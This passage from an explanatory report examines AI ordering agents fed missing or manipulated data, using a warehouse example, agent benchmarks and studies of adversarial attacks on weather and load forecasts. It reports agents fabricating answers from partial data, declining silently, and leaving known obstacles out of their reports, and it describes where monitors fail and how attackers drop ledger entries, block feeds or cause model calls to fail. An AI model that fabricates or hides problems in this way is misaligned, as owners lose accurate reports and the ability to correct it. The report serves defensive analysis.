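| With Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| With only the Monitor's code checks on the final answer | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |

The honesty prompt helped when the agent could detect that something had gone wrong, cutting fabrication from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission. It had no effect when results were partial, because an agent that treats partial data as complete has no reason to report a gap.

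Removing the reasoning made fabrication more common for every model and every fault, so the reasoning steps evidently catch some bad data, though they still miss a lot. An owner who turns off reasoning to save time or money loses that protection and can't detect the loss from the share of correct answers, which hardly changes.

The Monitor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. Once an error has appeared, the Monitor reviews each step and may advise the agent, for instance to stop repeating a call that can't succeed. When the agent proposes a final answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool result and recalculates sums and averages from the rows the tools returned. The Monitor's model then checks only whether the agent has answered the right question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

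The code checks replaced a simpler design that asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of 118 answers that the simpler design rejected, 39 were correct and 46 were wrong, so it was close to useless. A model that can't see the true data can't judge an answer any better than the agent can.

The finished Monitor reduced fabrication for all four models and raised the share of correct answers for three. For the fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and fabrication fell by 6.9 points. The Monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps.

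It helped least with partial results. In 224 of the 324 runs of that type, the Monitor never acted, because it acts only after an error and a shortened result doesn't produce one. Recalculation can't find the problem either, because if half the rows are missing, adding up the other half again gives the same total the agent reported.

### Stopping, and saying so

Sometimes the right response to missing data is to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair are almost identical, but one contains a single problem, such as a broken tool, that should make the agent decline or ask for clarification. To pass, an agent must complete the sound task and decline the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

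The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On pairs with a tool failure, scores averaged about 56%, ranging from 25.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. When two sources contradicted each other, agents passed only 28% of the pairs on average. This fits the results of Kaynar and colleagues, in which agents handled obvious failures better than inconsistent data.

Some of the low scores reflect an inability to complete the sound tasks. GPT-5 passed only 62.3% of the pairs with a tool failure, but whenever it completed the sound task in a pair, it also declined the broken one. But for problems that emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop occurred after a tool result had already shown the agent what was wrong.

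Liu and colleagues count an agent as having declined properly only if it says so. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have declined, the agent took no harmful action but didn't say that it was holding back. They describe this outcome as harmless, although it gives the user nothing to act on. In the warehouse, an agent that places no order and tells no one leaves the shelves 100 units short four days later, the same shortage an attacker would cause by changing the count from 174 to 274. Someone could prevent the shortage by ordering by hand, but only if they heard about the missing count in time.

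More capable models don't necessarily report such problems more reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, includes a test called "Blocker Deception". According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In its launch announcement, OpenAI says that this happened in two tests, gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle, and says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

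Unlike in silent ingestion, the agent here has noticed the gap, but its owner still doesn't hear about it. Instructions may therefore help more, as they did with visible errors in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues.

### How missing data becomes false data

An attacker can produce the false count of 274 without forging anything. Suppose the stock tool returns a list of changes instead of a single total, and on Tuesday morning the list should have three entries:

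| Entry | Units |
|---|---|
| Count on Monday morning | 174 |
| Sales on Monday | −100 |
| Delivery on Tuesday morning | +100 |

The total is 174, and the agent should order 100 units. If the attacker removes the sales entry, the other two add up to 274, and the agent orders nothing. Both remaining entries are true, and if the stock system signs each one separately, both signatures are valid.

The attacker chooses the direction of the error by choosing which entries to remove. Without the delivery entry, the total would be 74 and the agent would order 200. But if every entry in a list is a number of units on a shelf, removing entries can only lower the count and make the agent buy too much.

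This attack may need no more access than causing an ordinary outage. If the tool fetches sales and deliveries in separate requests, someone on the network could block the request for sales, provided they could tell the two apart by their timing or destination. If the tool is written to report an error when a request fails, the agent faces an outage. If it is written to ignore the failure and return only the deliveries, the agent adds up partial data and gets a false count.

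If the agent then saves or reports only the total, anyone who uses it later can't tell from it that data is missing. If the tool had reported the failed request, the agent could have assumed average sales of 100, estimated the stock at 174 and placed the right order.

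## Inventory feeds and wrong orders

A false stock count changes the water agent's order the same morning, but it does not affect the shelves until four days later, when that order is due. The delay hides the attack while it is going on and slows the recovery afterwards.

Companies are already designing agents much like this one. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which one agent reads live stock levels through MCP servers, compares them with demand forecasts and sends signals that trigger purchases. It passes large anomalies to a person for review.

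### Stock that doesn't exist

Suppose that from Monday on, an attacker makes the feed report 300 units more than the true count. Customers take exactly 100 units a day, and those who find the shelves empty wait. The stock system subtracts the units the warehouse owes them, so a negative number in the table means units owed.

| Morning | True stock | Stock in the feed | In transit | Order | True stock at closing |
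|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 174 | 474 | 300 | 0 | 74 |
| Tuesday | 174 | 474 | 200 | 0 | 74 |
| Wednesday | 174 | 474 | 100 | 0 | 74 |
| Thursday | 174 | 474 | 0 | 100 | 74 |
| Friday | 74 | 374 | 100 | 100 | −26 |
| Saturday | −26 | 274 | 200 | 100 | −126 |
| Sunday | −126 | 174 | 300 | 100 | −226 |
| Monday | −126 | 174 | 300 | 100 | −226 |

On the first Monday the agent adds 474 and 300, gets 774 and orders nothing, because its target is 574. It orders nothing on Tuesday or Wednesday either. By Thursday the apparent total has dropped to 474, and the agent goes back to ordering 100 a day.

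It never makes up the three missing orders. After each morning's order it believes it has 574 units in stock and on the way, but it really has 274, and these must last through five days in which customers want 500. With $e$ for the number of false units and the earlier symbols for the rest, the shortfall at closing settles at

$$(r+L)\mu - (S - e) = 500 - (574 - 300) = 226$$

The safety stock covers 74 of the false units, which leaves the warehouse owing customers 226 units. With the usual variation in demand, the number owed would vary around 226 with a standard deviation of about 45, so a day without a shortage would be very rare. If customers went elsewhere instead of waiting, the warehouse would sell 274 units every five days instead of 500.

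The shelves look normal until Thursday evening because the agent ordered that week's deliveries before the attack began. A manager checking the shelves on Thursday would find the usual 174 units. The supplier could notice the missing order on Monday, but a customer skipping a day is hardly alarming. By Sunday the agent's own figures are back to normal, with 174 units in stock, 300 in transit and an order of 100, and they stay that way for as long as the attack lasts.

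Suppose the owner recounts the stock on Friday evening, after the shelves run out, and corrects the feed before Saturday's order. The agent then finds the true total of 174 and orders 400 units, which arrive on Wednesday. The warehouse receives nothing on Sunday and 100 units each on Monday and Tuesday, so the number owed still climbs to 226 and stays there until Wednesday morning. Unless the supplier can rush a delivery, the shortages are the same as if nobody had recounted. A recount on Monday evening would have limited the shortage to 26 units owed overnight on Friday, but nobody had a reason to recount that early.

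### Shipments missing from the record

The agent has so far kept its own record of how many units are in transit. It could instead read that figure from a supplier's shipment feed, which would show when orders are cancelled or lost. If an attacker removes the 300 units in transit from this feed on Monday, the agent calculates a total of 174 and orders 400 units instead of 100.

A one-day omission largely corrects itself. On Tuesday the agent sees all its shipments again and skips three orders. The 400 units arrive on Friday, bringing the stock to 474, and the surplus is gone by the following Monday. Surplus bottled water only has to be stored for a few days, but some surplus milk might have to be thrown away.

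If the omission continues, the agent orders 400 units every morning from Monday to Thursday, because no extra delivery has arrived yet to reveal the mistake. By the second Monday the warehouse holds 1,374 units, almost eight times its usual stock. The agent orders nothing for 12 days while the excess sells, then begins another round of large orders. The warehouse never runs short, but it buys more water than it can store.

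These calculations treat the agent as a formula, but a language model may do better or worse than one. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested three models on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, some of which included shipments that never arrived. The models often identified lost orders, which the standard formula couldn't do. On a normalised measure of profit, the formula alone averaged 0.445, Gemini 3 Flash alone averaged 0.494, and Gemini 3 Flash given the formula's recommendation averaged 0.538. But the models sometimes lost track of goods in transit or mistook random variation for a change in demand.

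The ability to recognise lost shipments could make the missing-shipment attack easier, because an agent that is quick to conclude that shipments are lost may order 400 units without questioning the feed. Baek and colleagues didn't test such false reports. But in their classroom experiment with 69 participants, people who reviewed the model's recommendations earned more than the model alone (0.534 against 0.482), partly by stepping in when it failed to recognise lost orders.

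### Ordinary record errors

A manager who finds 300 units missing has good reason to suspect a mistake before an attack. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Theft, spoilage, misplaced goods and scanning mistakes can all cause such errors. The percentage doesn't show how large the errors were, and a record that is off by one unit does little harm.

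Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in these errors, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. DeHoratius and Raman also identified auditing practices that reduce errors. Inventory errors are still a problem. In *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, Rekik, Rogelio and colleagues (2026) studied 24,000 products in 11 stores to find out how promotions, perishability and audits affect them.

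Where errors are this common, staff presumably correct a bad count and move on, which would leave an attacker in control of the feed.

### The bullwhip effect and the beer game

The false count also misleads the supplier, which sees only the warehouse's orders. If the feed is corrected on Saturday, the orders from Monday to Saturday are 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 and 400 units, although customers wanted 100 units every day. A supplier that cut production on Wednesday might be unable to fill Saturday's order, which would prolong the shortage.

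Orders can swing like this without any attack. In the bullwhip effect, small changes in customer demand grow into larger changes in orders at each step up the supply chain. Suppose daily sales rise from 100 to 120 and the agent takes this as the new average. It orders 120 to replace what it sold and another 100 to raise its stock to the new target, which covers five days of sales. If the supplier follows the same rule and takes 220 as the new daily demand, it orders 820, more than eight times the usual 100, after a 20% rise in sales.

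Most forecasts average over several days, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. According to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), an order-up-to rule always creates a bullwhip effect when it forecasts with a moving average or exponential smoothing, two common methods, whatever the demand pattern or delivery time. With a fixed target such as 574, the agent reorders what it sold, so the swings don't grow.

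The standard way to study the effect is the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to one another, and both orders and shipments take time to arrive. Players pay for unsold stock and pay more for orders they can't fill.

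*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reviews earlier research on what causes these swings. John Sterman, a researcher at MIT, found that players don't fully count the goods they have ordered but not yet received, so they keep ordering. Later experiments by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed the usual business causes, such as uncertain forecasts and fluctuating prices, and the bullwhip effect remained. Hiding the 300 units in transit from the water agent forces it into a more extreme version of this mistake, because it counts none of its incoming goods when the feed shows none.

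### Language models in the beer game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) put a language model in charge of each company in the beer game. Each set-up ran 30 times under identical conditions, for 25 simulated weeks per run. With the best settings, the agents' costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams playing the same game.

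The averages hide large differences between runs. The table shows total costs, with the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The last two rows show the effects of training the model and of capping its spending. (The paper gives the cap's effects as percentages, so the costs in that row are approximate.)

| Agents | Mean cost | Cost of worst run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
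| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained for the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |
| Qwen-3 4B, with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |

Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". In any given week, the retailer's orders hardly varied between runs, but the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. The differences also grew over time, because one odd order changes the stock and shipments that later orders depend on.

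The paper separates the variation in an order $q$ into a part due to customer demand $D$ and a part due to the agents:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the average order changes when demand changes, and the second measures how much orders still differ when demand is the same. To isolate the second, Long and colleagues held customer demand at four units a week, which makes the first term zero. Orders still differed substantially from run to run.

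Taking the most frequent of many answers, a common remedy for an erratic model, didn't help here, even with 100 answers per order. Long and colleagues give two reasons. The models share systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders, and voting reproduces them. The supply chain also amplifies any remaining randomness, so voting would have to remove nearly all of it. The second reason seems to explain more of the variation, since an error shared by every sample would make all the runs costly without making them differ. Voting wouldn't protect against a false feed, because all 100 answers would be based on the same false count.

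Training worked much better. Long and colleagues had the model play many simulated games and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than comparable ones. All four companies shared what the model learned. When each company instead trained its own model on its own costs, the results were worse than with no training. A single warehouse that can't learn from its suppliers' results may therefore not get the same benefit.

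The spending cap, which needs no training, limited the agents' total spending to twice the total customer demand and roughly halved the variation between runs. Its effect on cost is less certain, because in an earlier test in the same paper a budget limit saved only 3% with Qwen-3 4B, compared with 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick, two models that place more extreme orders to begin with.

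A cap on orders protects against false data only when the data would make the agent order too much. Suppose the water agent may order at most 200 units a day. If its feed keeps omitting shipments, its stock peaks at 774 units instead of 1,374. The cap does not prevent the three orders of zero that follow the false 300 units, and it slows the recovery because the agent has to spread its catch-up order over three days. The shelves return to normal on Friday instead of Wednesday.

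*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) presents agents as more stable. Teams of identical agents reliably produced the bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than people's orders had in earlier experiments. The two findings are compatible, since agents can be steadier than people and still too erratic for an owner to rely on.

An agent's instructions can also make the swings worse. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested beer-game agents with different attitudes to risk. Agents that put avoiding shortages first ordered too much and amplified swings in demand the most, while risk-neutral agents amplified them the least. An owner who responds to a shortage by telling the agent to guard more carefully against running out could therefore make the swings larger.

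### MANGO Arena and the order of zero

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a newer test, uses a different game with stricter limits on the players. Four agents each run a company in a supply chain adapted from a classroom factory game. They can't spend more cash than they have or order more than 60 units at a time. The agents ran on three small models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and for the supplier at the far end of the chain it was 13 to 179 times. A textbook order-up-to rule with a simple forecast produced ratios of 6 to 7 for the retailer and 41 to 120 for the supplier. Each range covers games with and without a fire at the supplier's plant.

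Much of the amplification came from ordering in batches, although the game gave the agents no reason to do so. Agents running on DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, then placed a few large orders. This can make an attack harder to notice, because three orders of zero in a row would stand out in the water agent's records but not in those of an agent that often skips orders.

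Some of the zeros were failed calls to the model, which the software recorded as orders of zero. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's failed because of rate limits or because the model ran out of output space before it finished its answer. Raising the output limit didn't fully solve this, because in seven later calls DeepSeek used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. Amar presents this as a flaw in the evaluation, and changed the software to record failed calls separately. In a working warehouse, the same design would let an attacker cancel an order by making the agent's call to its model fail.

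Amar also reran games with the same customer demand and no failed calls. In one case, the supplier's ratio rose about 17-fold, from 8.0 to 134.2. A single before-and-after comparison would therefore be poor evidence that an attack had changed an agent's orders. The study also used only three demand patterns per condition, which is too few to show how a particular model responds to a fire.

### Shortage alerts and stockpiling

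Accurate information can also lead agents to order too much. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated the US market for medicines, with language models acting as the drug regulator (the FDA), the manufacturers and a group of hospital buyers. It compared a policy of announcing only confirmed shortages with one that also warned of possible shortages at the first signs.

Early warnings raised average stockpiling by buyers from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply stayed about the same. Buyers stocked up because running out would cost them more than holding spare medicine. Manufacturers mostly didn't expand, because they were unsure whether the extra demand would last.

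Announcements were still useful. In simulations of real shortages, the simulated shortage lasted on average 4.5% longer than the real one under the first policy, compared with 19.1% longer when the regulator stayed silent. Buyers have the same reasons to stock up whether or not a warning is true, so a forged alert might well have the same effect as a real one, though Cui and colleagues didn't test this. Joo and colleagues found a similar problem with typhoon warnings, which on average raised costs in every supply chain run by language models.

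These studies of ordering agents test error and disruption, but none includes an attacker who chooses which number to falsify and when. They therefore show how a supply chain handles a bad order, but not how easily someone could cause one.

*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) does include an attacker, but the target is a statistical forecasting model, not a language model. The attacker altered past demand figures and cut the recommended stock from 136 units to 116. One version of the attack would have set off a monitor that checked for sudden changes in the data, but another reached the same result undetected by lowering the demand figures gradually over the three previous weekends. An attacker could alter the water agent's sales history in a similar way.

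### Goods held in shopping baskets

An attacker can mislead an ordering agent without tampering with its feed. In denial of inventory, bots put goods in online shopping baskets, or reserve seats or rooms, and never pay. *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory*, part of a catalogue of automated threats from the software security foundation OWASP, distinguishes this from scalping, in which the attacker buys the goods, and from denial of service, which uses up a server's resources.

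Suppose the warehouse sells online and bots hold 100 of its 174 units in their baskets. The feed correctly reports 74 units available. The agent adds the 300 in transit, gets a total of 374, and orders 200. That order would be right if real customers held the 100 units, but because bots hold them, it is 100 units too large. In the meantime, real customers can buy only 74. The feed is accurate and complete, so neither a signature nor a recount would reveal the attack. An agent that also treated full baskets as a sign of rising demand would order still more.

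*When Features Gets Exploited*, by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues, describes a real attack from May 2022. Their company, Amadeus, runs booking systems for airlines, which hold a selected seat for between 30 minutes and several hours before payment is due. The attackers reserved seats on one flight, mostly for groups of six, and booked them again as soon as each hold expired. When Amadeus limited bookings to four passengers, the attackers switched to groups of four. When it blocked their browsers based on technical characteristics, they changed those characteristics within 5.3 hours on average. They stopped two days before the flight departed.

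The motives for these attacks are more obvious than those for most false stock counts. Chiapponi and colleagues list harming a competitor, reselling scarce goods at a higher price, and holding cheap seats until the airline lowers its fares. Attackers also need only the access that any customer has.

### Ordering outages in 2025

Two cyberattacks in 2025 show how much a company can lose when its ordering systems stop working. The British retailer Marks & Spencer suspended online orders for about six weeks after an attack in April, and estimated the loss at about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings. In June, an attack on United Natural Foods, a large American grocery wholesaler, disrupted its ordering and deliveries. The company estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

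Neither loss involved an AI agent. The attackers disrupted the companies' computer systems, and both companies knew within days that something was badly wrong. The figures therefore show the cost of a long, visible outage across a whole business. A single false feed would probably cost far less, though it could go unnoticed for longer.

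## Weather feeds and wrong preparations

Suppose the water agent's customers take 130 units a day in a heatwave instead of 100. If the agent expects five hot days, it raises its target from 574 to 724 and orders 150 extra units. If an attacker forged the heatwave, the warehouse has a day and a half of surplus water, which soon sells. If the attacker instead hides a real heatwave, the agent keeps its target at 574 while customers want about 650 units over the five days, and the chance of running short rises from 5% to about 96%.

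For bottled water, hiding a real heatwave does far more harm than faking one. Other preparations for bad weather cost so much that a false alarm also does harm.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the agent also decides whether to protect the warehouse from flooding when a storm approaches. Moving the stock and hiring pumps costs $20,000, whether or not the storm comes. If it comes, these preparations prevent $100,000 of damage.

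Write $C$ for the cost of preparing, $L$ for the loss that preparing avoids, and $p$ for the probability of the storm. Preparing always costs $C$, while doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. It therefore pays to prepare when $pL > C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

This is the cost-loss rule. For the warehouse the threshold is 20,000/100,000, or 20%.

An attacker can exploit the rule by forging a forecast that is too high or too low. If the true chance of a storm is 5% and the forged forecast puts it above 20%, the agent spends $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. If the true chance is 60% and the forged forecast puts it below 20%, the agent does nothing and faces an expected loss of $60,000, which it could have avoided for $20,000.

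The cost of a missing forecast depends on what the agent does without it. Suppose one forecast in eleven gives a 60% chance of a storm and the rest give 5%, so the average is 10%. An agent with no forecast might use that average and not prepare, because 10% is below the 20% threshold for preparing. The table compares the expected cost in each case with the expected cost if the agent had received the true forecast.

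| Case | True chance of a storm | Does the agent prepare? | Expected cost | With the true forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 5% | Yes | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Hidden storm | 60% | No | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Forecast missing at random | 10% on average | No | $10,000 | about $6,400 | about $3,600 |
| Forecast blocked before a likely storm | 60% | No | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

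A random outage does little harm because on most days the agent would have done nothing anyway. But an attacker who can see the forecast before blocking it can choose a day when the agent would have acted, and then a missing forecast does as much harm as a forged one.

The owner could tell the agent to prepare whenever the forecast is missing. The attacker could then block forecasts on calm days, at $15,000 a time. The better fallback depends on why forecasts go missing. Let $a$ be the share of missing forecasts that an attacker has blocked before likely storms, with the rest missing at random. The chance of a storm when the forecast is missing is then

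$$0.1(1-a) + 0.6a = 0.1 + 0.5a$$

This exceeds 20% when $a$ exceeds one fifth. In that case, the agent should prepare when it has no forecast, at least until the attacker notices and changes tactics.

### How wrong the forecast has to be

The two choices cost $C$ and $pL$, so a wrong choice costs the difference between them:

$$|pL - C| = L\left|p - \frac{C}{L}\right|$$

The last factor is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. The attacker has to distort the forecast by at least this distance to make the agent choose wrongly, so a distortion of $d$ can cost at most $dL$ in expectation. Moving the storm forecast by two percentage points costs the warehouse at most $2,000, and usually nothing. The $40,000 loss requires a distortion of at least 40 points, from 60% to below 20%.

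This is somewhat reassuring, because a check that catches only large distortions would still prevent most of the expected harm from any one decision. But expected harm is an average, and if the agent ignores a 60% risk and the storm arrives, the owner is $80,000 worse off than if the agent had prepared. The harm from small distortions also adds up if the attacker repeats them.

They add up across readers too. A public forecast reaches many businesses, each with its own costs and so its own threshold. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and every business stands to lose $L$. An attacker who shifts the forecast by $d$ misleads only the businesses whose thresholds lie in between, and the average harm per business is

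$$\int_0^d xL\,dx = \frac{Ld^2}{2}$$

If $L$ is $100,000, a shift of 10 points costs $500 per business, and a shift of 40 points, four times as large, costs sixteen times as much, or $8,000.

All of this assumes that the agent compares the forecast with the right threshold. A language model may not.

### Language models under typhoon warnings

Joo and colleagues tested language models with a version of the beer game in which a port lies between the overseas factory and the importer. A typhoon approaches, and in half of the cases it closes the port for three days. The same model runs all four companies, and every company receives the same warnings.

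The typhoon is due on day 18. On day 11 a warning gives a 50% chance that the port will close. On day 15 an update raises this to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and on day 16 the port announces its decision. The warnings are well calibrated, since the port closes in 70% of cases after an update to 70%. An order takes four days to arrive, so after the first warning the importer has only days 11 and 12 to place orders that will arrive before a closure on day 17.

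Customers buy four units a day on average, so the importer loses 12 units of supply in a three-day closure. For comparison, the researchers used a fixed formula that adds the expected shortage to the importer's target stock, so it adds 6 units under a 50% warning and 8.4 under a 70% warning. The cheapest version of the formula added only half the expected shortage. It lowered average costs by about 1% over 1,000 sequences of customer demand, so even a company that used the warnings well had little to gain from them.

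The language models did worse. Three of the four ordered about two to four times as many extra units as the full formula did, and average costs rose in all four chains. The rise was statistically significant for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, where costs rose in all ten test sequences of customer demand. Costs rose in five of the ten sequences for GPT-6.1 Terra and seven for GPT-6.2 Sol, which could be due to chance.

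Part of the problem was that the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up in most of the chains. This drew goods away from the importer, the only company the port supplies directly, just before the importer needed them. In the formula's own chain, warnings raised costs whenever all four companies added a buffer, however small.

The agents in the Sonnet chain also gave little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received, a familiar mistake in the beer game. They ordered more while the port was closed, although nothing could arrive until it reopened. When a closure followed a 70% warning, the importer's unfilled orders were three times what they were without a warning.

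Some of the warnings in Joo and colleagues' runs turned out to be false alarms, though none were forged. A forged warning would look the same to the agent, so the runs with false alarms give a rough idea of how much harm a forgery might do.

The paper gives the cost of a false alarm directly only for cases where the update lowered the chance to 30%. The cost after an update to 70% follows by subtraction. For Terra, all the runs in which the port stayed open contributed 14.2 to the average cost of having warnings. The runs with an update to 30% have a probability of 0.35 and cost 28.2 extra, while those with an update to 70% have a probability of 0.15 and cost an unknown $x$. So

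$$14.2 = 0.35 \times 28.2 + 0.15x$$

and $x$ is about 29. The table gives the same estimate for the other chains. Costs are in the game's own units, and extra orders are for the case where the chance rose to 70%.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered | Average effect of warnings on cost | False alarm after update to 70% (estimate) | False alarm after update to 30% |
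|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 593 | 14.0 | −2 | +26 | +20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17 | +29 | +28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26 | +57 | +43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +62 | +63 | +55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169 | +161 | +144 |

On these figures, a forged warning would raise the language models' costs by 5% to 15% over the 40-day game. Any company that responds to warnings will pay something for a false one. The formula's costs rise for this reason, and Terra's rose by hardly more.

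The last column is a warning against relying on quick corrections. By the time the update lowered the chance to 30%, the agents had placed most of their extra orders and couldn't cancel them, so the correction saved them little. (A full retraction might save more than a reduction to 30%.)

These inferences come from a small experiment that used ten demand sequences, one prompt wording and models set to low reasoning effort. An attacker could do more damage by claiming a 95% chance of a typhoon or forging a new warning every month. An attacker who controlled only one company's feed might do less, because in the experiment all four companies saw the warning and reacted together.

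In the same results, when the port closed after a 70% warning, all four chains had higher average costs than in the same closure with no warning, by between 6 and 204 units. An attacker who suppressed the warnings would therefore have saved these companies money. This reflects how the models used the warnings more than the value of forecasts in general. The agents without a warning still learned of the closure a day in advance, and a shortage of a few units is much less serious than a flooded warehouse, where preparing for a 60% risk saves $40,000 on average.

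### Changing a forecast through its measurements

If the agent accepts only forecasts signed by a genuine forecasting service, an attacker who controls its weather tool still cannot change them without manipulating the measurements that the service uses.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, showed how little those measurements might need to change. They attacked GenCast, Google's weather model, which learned from past weather records instead of simulating the physics of the atmosphere. GenCast takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, each a grid of about five million values, and predicts the state 12 hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own predictions as inputs.

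The attack works backwards from the forecast the attacker wants. Write $f$ for the model, $X^{t-1}$ and $X^t$ for the two states, and $\delta$ for the small changes that the attacker adds to them. The function $\mathcal{A}$ measures how far the forecast is from the attacker's goal, such as a hurricane over London. The attacker looks for changes that minimise

$$\mathcal{A}\big(f(X^t + \delta^t,\; X^{t-1} + \delta^{t-1})\big)$$

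while keeping the changes to each variable at zero on average, with a standard deviation below a fixed limit. A program estimates which way to nudge each value, adjusts them all, scales the changes back to fit the limit and repeats this 50 times. Because GenCast starts each forecast from random noise, the researchers also had to find changes that work whatever the noise happens to be.

Imgrund and colleagues set the limit on the attacker's noise by asking what one satellite could do. About a hundred weather satellites feed the main European forecasting system, so an average one accounts for over 1% of the error in the observations. They allowed the attacker much less, at most 0.25% of the normal error in a short-range forecast.

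They then tried to make forecasts show extreme weather two days ahead at 100 places chosen at random from the world's 1,000 largest population centres. On average, extreme wind or heat required noise of about 0.08%, and extreme rain required less than 0.05%. At the full 0.25%, the attack raised forecast wind speeds by 111 km/h, temperatures by 24.6°C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. Imgrund and colleagues summarise this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is a little misleading because the percentages in the experiments describe the size of the added noise, not the number of altered values.

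The attack could also hide real events, using noise of up to 0.25%. It removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, from the region's forecast. In the altered forecast, the storm released its rain over the sea and weakened before reaching land, which would look reasonable to a forecaster. The attack also moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. The attempt to hide Europe's 2006 heatwave was less convincing, because the forecast showed temperatures of 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea in the middle of the heatwave.

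A statistical test rarely caught the invented events. Added noise makes the measurements vary more, so Imgrund and colleagues tested for extra variation. They generously assumed that the defender knows exactly how much the measurements normally vary. The test detected 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. Two older attack methods needed far more noise, and the same test caught them more than 95% of the time in five of six cases. The researchers did not run the test on the hidden events, which were allowed more noise and might be easier to detect.

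The cost-loss rule limits the harm from a small distortion of the forecast, but this attack can distort the forecast greatly by changing the measurements only slightly. A forecasting service could compare each extreme forecast with a traditional physics-based one. That might expose an invented hurricane but not a hidden one, because a forecast that leaves out the hurricane would not be extreme enough to trigger the comparison.

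The attack requires full access to the model, including the internal numbers it learned in training. Imgrund and colleagues consider such access plausible because developers have published many of the leading weather models. If developers stopped publishing them, the attack would become much harder. An attacker without access could learn by trial and error, but 1,000 trials on a system that makes a new forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days. Building a copy of the model from its published forecasts would also be slow.

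An attacker would need more than access to the model. The researchers altered the finished grid, but a real attacker would control only some of the readings that go into it. The researchers also calculated their changes from that grid, which doesn't exist until the forecasting service has combined all its sources, so a real attacker would have to predict much of it in advance. Forecasters also update their predictions continually, so the attacker would have to maintain the deception through each update. A government that operates satellites might manage all this. Someone who wants one warehouse to waste $20,000 would find it easier to compromise the weather tool.

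*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents a more selective attack, which changes the forecast in one region and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. In its example, a false forecast of heavy rain in Iowa might lead farmers to delay planting while the attacker profits from crop investments. An earlier method could produce such a forecast but left visible marks elsewhere in the input data. FABLE splits the data into slow and rapid variations across space and time and puts most of its changes into the rapid ones, where they disturb the overall pattern less. It too assumes full access to the model.

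### The attack on electricity forecasts

Older research shows that attackers sometimes don't need that access. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) studied the forecasts that electricity companies use to decide which power stations to run the next day. These depend on temperature, because people use power for heating and cooling, and companies often get temperature forecasts from online weather services. The attackers in the study could change only the temperature forecasts and didn't know the electricity model's parameters.

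The attackers could still work out whether to raise or lower each temperature. In one version of the attack, they trained a substitute model on past data and used it to calculate the false temperatures. In the other, they sent the real model a slightly higher and a slightly lower temperature and compared its outputs, repeating this for each value they could alter.

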